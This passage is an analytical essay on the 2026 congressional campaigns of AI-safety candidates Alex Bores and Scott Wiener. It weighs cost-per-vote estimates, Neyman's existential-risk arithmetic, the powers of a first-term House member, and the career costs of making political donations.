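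The evidence for all this is thin. Nobody compared the voters canvassers met with similar voters they didn't meet, and because the ballot is secret, canvassers couldn't check how anyone voted. In one of the best pitches, which took about thirty seconds, a canvasser told voters that one of Trump's biggest donors was paying for attacks on Bores. The canvasser guessed that this raised a voter's chance of choosing Bores from 45 to 70 percent. Another reader said Smith's figure of a third of a vote per hour matched long experience, but described a good four-hour shift as one solid conversation and a few weaker ones. That shift would match Smith's figure only if a solid conversation won roughly a whole vote.

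Readers also disagreed about how many canvassers a campaign can use before more stop helping. Smith argued that NY-12, with about a thousand blocks, could take 50 canvassers at a time before voters grew tired of them, and that volunteers did almost as well on ordinary corners as on all but the best ones. A volunteer for the Australian Greens replied that in inner-city Brisbane, adding volunteers had stopped helping before there were 100 of them. The comparison is imperfect because voting is compulsory in Australia, so canvassers there cannot help by reminding supporters to vote, which is a large part of the job in an American primary. The same volunteer also had a low opinion of the data analysis in Australian politics.

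Smith wrote that the data on political advertising was "pretty clear", and he added two studies after a reader asked for a citation. He had already said that he was mostly deferring to others. His main example was the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa, where a super PAC spent about $10 million for Josh Turek. Turek went from 15 points behind in the polls to winning by about 25. If the ads caused the whole change, they cost about $130 per vote, though Smith allowed that $200 might be closer to the truth. The race is good evidence that ads can work, but not of what they usually cost per vote, because people remember the races in which the polls moved.

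### The estimates beside the result

Bores lost by 4.1 points, or about 5,000 votes, which implies a turnout of roughly 120,000. Closing the gap would have taken about 1,000 more people giving $3,500 each at April's prices, or 15,000 hours of good canvassing. Smith had imagined 100 outgoing people handing out flyers all day for two weeks, which he called an unprecedented effort for a House campaign. By his figures, they would have gained Bores about 3,400 votes, too few to close the gap.

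So no ordinary donor or volunteer came close to changing the result. This is consistent with the forecasts. Neyman had thought all along that Bores would more likely lose than win, and his October model gave only a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Testing a forecast like that would require counting how often the margin was that small across many races with similar odds. If anything, the race was closer than Neyman expected in October, when he guessed that Lasher would get 35 percent and Bores 25.

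Smith predicted before the vote that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, many people would draw the wrong lesson, feel cheated and stop listening to Smith about elections. He pointed out that a comfortable win would have made everyone's efforts just as unnecessary.

Outside groups spent about $37 million on the race, going by AInauten's totals plus the money from Bloomberg's super PAC. At $300 per vote, that would have won about 125,000 votes, slightly more than the total cast in the district. Even at April's $700, it would have won more than 50,000. Some voters may have changed their minds several times, and super PAC money is probably less effective than a campaign's own, but the average cost per vote must have been far above $300. The last ads before the vote were probably worse value than the average. Neyman's $300 may have been right for the first million or two, but by June a donor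 paying for more television was probably getting fewer than the four votes Smith estimated.

The margin alone isn't enough to estimate how much money would have changed the result. About $19 million in outside spending favoured Bores and about $18 million favoured Lasher, so the two sides' spending may largely have cancelled out.

A well-funded campaign can also lose because the candidate is weak. In *Coming around to political donations*, a donor who gave to both Wiener and Bores recalls Carrick Flynn, a pandemic-preparedness candidate who lost a House race in 2022, "and not for lack of funding". The donor concluded that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate, and that a previous local election win is a good sign. Bores had such a win, and he came much closer to winning than his early odds suggested.

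### The case for giving to Wiener

On the day Wiener announced, Neyman rated a donation to him about 75 percent as good as a launch-day donation to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi might not retire. Neyman thought she was 60 percent likely to retire, and gave Wiener a 45 percent chance of winning if she did and 10 percent if she did not. If her retirement had been certain, he would have rated the two donations almost equally.

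Donations would have affected the two races differently, though. Advertising is cheaper in San Francisco, and an extra vote helps a candidate near even odds more than a long shot. But Wiener already had $1 million, and most local politicians had made up their minds about him, so a big launch would win fewer endorsements. Neyman also saw some value in showing Wiener that AI safety supporters would stand by him after the fight over SB 1047. The original estimate left out that Wiener could stay in the California Senate for two more years if he lost, which made his defeat less harmful than it looked.

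Donors could also wait for Pelosi to decide whether to retire. Neyman advised slightly against waiting, partly because he thought a strong launch might encourage her to retire. Once she announced her retirement, he urged donors who had waited to give now. By his figures, waiting had reduced the effect of their donations by only about a tenth, and it had let them avoid the risk of backing a challenger to Pelosi.

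The top-two system made the full $7,000 worth giving, because Wiener was likely to face a serious opponent in November. His campaign could keep the second $3,500 even if he lost that election, and it had a use for the money, since in mid-October it had no more cash left than Connie Chan's. But he led in the polls throughout, so a typical gift probably did no more to change his result than it did to change Bores's.

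## What a seat in Congress can do, and whether to seek one

Each donor or canvasser had a small chance of putting Bores or Wiener in Congress. The value of that chance depends on how much one of the House's 435 members can do about AI.

### A House member's means of influence

On the day Bores announced, Neyman listed several ways Bores could help if he won, including by influencing the budget. Congress spends about $7 trillion a year, and individual members can often steer a tiny share of it. Neyman thought a member who put AI safety first might get $1 billion for it in a budget. He put the average gain at about $50 million a year, equivalent to a 1 in 20 chance of the full $1 billion each year.

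A member can also add safety provisions to a broad AI bill, or make a vague bill more specific, by proposing amendments and advising colleagues who don't know the subject. Neyman thought that Bores, if elected, might be the only member of Congress who both understood AI safety and made it a priority. Bores could also have sponsored a federal version of SB 1047, though Neyman doubted it could pass until voters were more frightened of AI or a friendlier president took office.

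Finally, House members sometimes go on to higher office. Neyman estimated that if Bores won, he would have a 4 percent chance of becoming a senator, 4 percent of getting a cabinet-level post, 2 percent of becoming governor and 0.2 percent of becoming president. A commerce secretary could have far more say over AI than any House member.

### What a first-term member can really do

New members have little formal power. In the 2019–2021 Congress, only 14 of the 101 new representatives were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. That count understates their influence, because text they write often ends up in someone else's bill. But party leaders decide what reaches the House floor, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and new members seldom sit on the committee that writes the spending bills.

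The fight over preemption shows how much a single vote can matter. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. One more opponent in the House might have defeated the bill, though leaders usually know how many votes they can spare. A member who had read the AI provision and told colleagues about it would probably have been more useful than an extra no vote.

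Republicans kept trying to revive the ban, an approach Wiener called "ham handed" in February 2026, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A leading House Democrat soon undercut it, and Democrats split over whether to compromise or push for sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

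The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If EPIC is right, a House seat is worth more, because federal preemption of those laws would require an act of Congress.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and planned to introduce many AI bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But President Trump can veto them, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the veto as a reason to expect lighter rules. Spending bills may be the best way to pass AI safety measures until 2029, because vetoing one risks a government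 shutdown.

### Wiener's plans

Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarises an interview Wiener gave to MIT Technology Review hours after his victory. He wants a powerful federal AI regulator, whistleblower protections, compulsory testing and audits, and a kill switch, and he opposes broad preemption. He was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, partly because Trump has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax".

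By December Wiener was asking for more, telling an Axios event that the new Congress should take "very strong action" in its first 100 days (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. He also wants to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, development and training.

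The audits and the kill switch resemble parts of SB 1047 that Wiener had to drop from SB 53. The cap and the block go further than any bill he or Bores passed, and further than his campaign platform, which promised a civilian regulator, fuller disclosure than SB 53 requires, and minimum safety standards. They have almost no chance of becoming law in 100 days under this president. Asking for them could make audits look moderate, or make colleagues take him less seriously.

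Much of what Wiener could do about AI would depend on his committees. He says he will seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. House select committees can usually hold hearings but not send bills to the floor, so a seat on an ordinary committee such as Science might be more useful. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, hopes to chair the Science Committee, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. In August 2024, she and Ro Khanna signed a letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, Wiener's best-known bill. Wiener will need help from people who opposed that bill, although Khanna's proposal for a federal AI regulator, which Wiener now cites, suggests that some of them have moved towards him. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, thinks it is unclear how much power a freshman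 will have over AI even in a sympathetic majority.

### The estimate of 1 in 5,000

Neyman estimated that electing Bores would cut existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. He multiplied four numbers:

- 5 percent, the difference in existential risk between a US government that makes generally wise decisions about AI and one that makes generally unwise ones
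- 10 percent, the share of those decisions that belongs to Congress, weighted by importance
- 2 percent, the improvement in Congress's handling of AI with Bores in it
- 2, because about half of his impact would come from outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary

Multiplying the factors gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002. Every factor is a judgement, and Neyman invited readers to use their own numbers.

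Neyman's figure of 2 percent for Bores looks high. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its decisions would be just under 0.2 percent, less than a tenth of Neyman's figure. A specialist on a subject most members ignore could have that much influence, but few first-term members have it on any subject.

The doubling for higher office is also generous. Neyman's estimates of Bores's chances of reaching higher office add up to about 10 percent. For half of Bores's expected impact to come from higher office, that office would have to be worth about ten times his whole House career. That may be fair for a commerce secretary at the right moment, but it would take Bores years to get there. Wiener says Congress cannot take "a year or two to figure it out". If he is right, most of the important decisions will come too early for a promotion to matter, and the factor should be close to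 1 instead of 2.

By Neyman's launch-day figures, a $3,500 gift had a 1 in 2,400 chance of electing Bores, and so about a 1 in 12 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the gift would save about 670 lives in expectation. If each of the three percentages is three times too high, it would save about 25. Even that is far more than the best global health charities can save with the same money, so it is easy to see why donors were persuaded. But almost any set of guesses gives an impressive answer when everyone's life is at stake, so the size of the answer is weak evidence that the guesses are right.

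### Lasher as the alternative

The 2 percent also has to be the difference between Bores and whoever would hold the seat instead. That turned out to be Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to regulate AI. He would probably vote the same way as Bores on nearly every AI bill.

So having Lasher in the seat instead of Bores means less priority for AI safety and less expertise. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and AI policy experts who worked with him told Neyman they were impressed by his grasp of technical detail. He had also shown with RAISE that he would use scarce political capital on AI safety, which Lasher has not had to do. But Lasher was once Governor Hochul's policy director and has closer ties to senior Democrats, so he may get more done with the same effort. If Lasher did half as much for AI safety as Bores would have, Neyman's estimate would fall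 to 1 in 10,000. Wiener's impact should be discounted for the same reason, since Connie Chan also wanted to rein in the industry, though she had no record comparable to his.

Congress has changed since Neyman wrote. In September 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office. Bores would no longer have been alone in caring about AI, but his expertise might have been more useful than in 2025 because members are now writing bills and need to get them right.

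### Leaving the state legislature

By moving to Congress, Wiener and Bores would give up seniority in state legislatures where they have shown they can pass AI laws, and become junior members of a body where passing laws is much harder.

Wiener gives up little by running, because California's term limits would have forced him out of the state Senate in 2028 anyway. Bores risked more, because Assembly terms last only two years and a member who runs for Congress normally gives up re-election. The value of a state seat also depends on whether Congress overrides state AI laws. If it does, a state legislator can do little about frontier developers, but if Congress keeps failing to act, the states will remain the only places with binding rules.

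Since his defeat, Bores has started a nonprofit called Who Decides. He launched it on 15 September with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, and it had already raised $10 million. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that Bores wants another $20 million in 2027. The group works through organisations already active in 11 battleground states, and hopes to get the advocacy groups Democrats trust to agree on a minimum AI agenda. Bores said that seven major presidential candidates, all Democrats, had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress, also all Democrats, had done so in the week after an Anthropic employee's widely reported resignation.

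If those contacts lead to anything, Bores is already doing some of the advising that Neyman hoped he would do from inside the House. He has no vote and cannot offer amendments, but he can spend all his time on AI. He probably owes much of this standing to the campaign. Most people who lose a primary don't gain it, because they haven't spent eight months as the national face of an issue.

### Carrick Flynn and the case against running

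The debate about whether people who worry about AI should run for office goes back to Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for an open House seat in Oregon. Flynn, a researcher on AI governance and pandemics, belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, spent millions of dollars supporting him. Flynn came second of nine in the Democratic primary, with about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas.

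A local Democratic organiser explained to Flynn's supporters why he had lost. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had more than 750 contributions from the state. Flynn's TV ads sometimes ran three times in an hour, yet voters kept asking the organiser what Flynn had done. By the organiser's count, the campaign and its allies spent $1,200 for each vote he received. The organiser thought the money would have done more for pandemic preparedness if donors had used it to approach Salinas.

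One of Flynn's supporters drew more hopeful lessons. Flynn had only recently moved back to Oregon, and opponents attacked him for voting in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. A candidate who prepared for years and held local office first could avoid such problems. The supporter guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists could have at least a 20 percent chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to it. That guess seems much too high, since Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance even though Bores had already won office and passed more bills in his first year than any other first-year legislator in New York.

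Another effective altruist argued that the movement should influence officials instead of trying to get its own members elected. Nearly all its American members lived in Democratic districts, so electing them would turn the movement into a faction of one party. Republicans would become harder to work with, and every rival candidate would have a reason to attack the movement in public. The writer thought the movement's best opportunities were in policies that nobody was fighting over, because a well-informed outsider can make progress when few people resist. The writer did not object to individuals running, and pointed out that hardly anyone discussing Flynn's defeat had suggested joining a congressional staff.

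Wiener and Bores avoided most of Flynn's weaknesses. Both were experienced legislators who had won elections in the areas they wanted to represent and had records on many subjects besides AI. They were also politicians before they took up AI safety. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the official sponsors of SB 1047, so outsiders were already influencing an official when Wiener wrote the bill. Supporting the two men for Congress was a way to follow the critic's advice.

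The warning about provoking opposition is much weaker now, because Leading the Future exists whether or not another AI safety candidate runs. The warning about parties still applies, because Bores's list of callers is entirely Democratic and any AI law before 2029 needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### Running compared with other work

Neyman guessed that a typical technical AI safety researcher working in government would do 1 to 3 percent as much good as Bores in the House. At 2 percent, fifty such researchers would do as much good as Bores. A researcher who would be as good a member as Bores should then run if the chance of winning is above 2 percent and running has no other downside. But a serious campaign takes years of preparation and millions of dollars from donors, and few researchers have shown that they can get a difficult bill to a vote.

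For someone who knows AI well but has no political base, working for a member or a committee is usually a better choice than running for Congress. Staff draft amendments, brief members before hearings and often know a bill better than its sponsor. They can start within months, and if their boss loses they can move to another office. Their main limit is that they can push only as far as the member wants, so it helps to have some members who care about AI safety.

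In what he called a wild guess, Neyman estimated that it takes $500,000 to $1 million to create one additional career in AI governance, for instance through training fellowships. His launch-day price for raising Bores's chances by one percentage point was $85,000. A hundred times that, $8.5 million, would create about ten careers. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less.

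Policy research is slower and its effects are harder to trace, but it can shape a law, as the academic report behind SB 53 did. Researchers can also advise both parties, which a candidate can hardly do. Donating and volunteering take the least time and don't require leaving a job, but one person's effect is tiny.

### The career cost of a donation

Political donations are public, and the Trump administration has applied illegal loyalty tests to applicants for some federal jobs. Neyman thinks the administration probably checks donations too. A donation to a Democrat could therefore keep someone out of a government job where they would have done more good than the donation did.

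Neyman turned this into a rule based on the chance that a donor will seek a government job, multiplied by the good they would do there as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. Under this rule, a technical researcher should give $7,000 if the result is below 2 percent, and a governance researcher should do so if it is below 1 percent.

The rule comes from weighing a donation's benefit against the chance that it loses the donor a job. Neyman estimated that a $7,000 launch-day gift would raise Bores's chance of winning by 0.07 percentage points. He roughly tripled this to 0.2 points, because someone willing to give to Bores would probably also give to later candidates who were about as good. He saw a 50 percent chance of an administration that discriminates by donations, and thought that under one, a technical researcher's donations had a 20 percent chance of losing them the job.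 The overall chance of losing the job this way is therefore 10 percent, and 10 percent of 2 percent is 0.2 percent, which equals the benefit. For governance researchers he doubled the 20 percent to 40, since he expected more discrimination in policy jobs, and this halves the limit.

A technical researcher who has a 10 percent chance of seeking a government job, and would be 3 percent as valuable in it as Bores would be in Congress, scores 0.3 percent and should donate. A policy researcher with a 50 percent chance and a value of 2 percent scores 1 percent, which is right at the limit.

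The tripling matters a lot, because the technical researcher's limit falls to about 0.7 percent for someone who gives only once. By April 2026, when $3,500 bought little more than 0.01 points, the limit for a single gift was about 0.1 percent. Neyman puts a typical technical researcher at 0.1 or 0.2 percent, so by his reasoning many of the people who should have given in October should not have given in April. Small gifts are even worse, because a $250 donation appears on the public record just as a large one does.

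Some readers thought the worry was exaggerated. One noted that JD Vance had called Trump an idiot and still became his vice president. Another replied that people working in government had confirmed that officials were checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. The first reader then softened the claim slightly. Vance's experience is a poor guide for junior applicants, who won't get the chance to explain an old donation to the president.

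Neyman would advise a junior researcher at a nonpartisan think tank not to give if a federal job is a real possibility in the next few years, but to give if they would find it hard to work for the Trump administration anyway. People with recent donations to Democrats on record have already hurt their chances of such a job somewhat, so another gift does them less harm.
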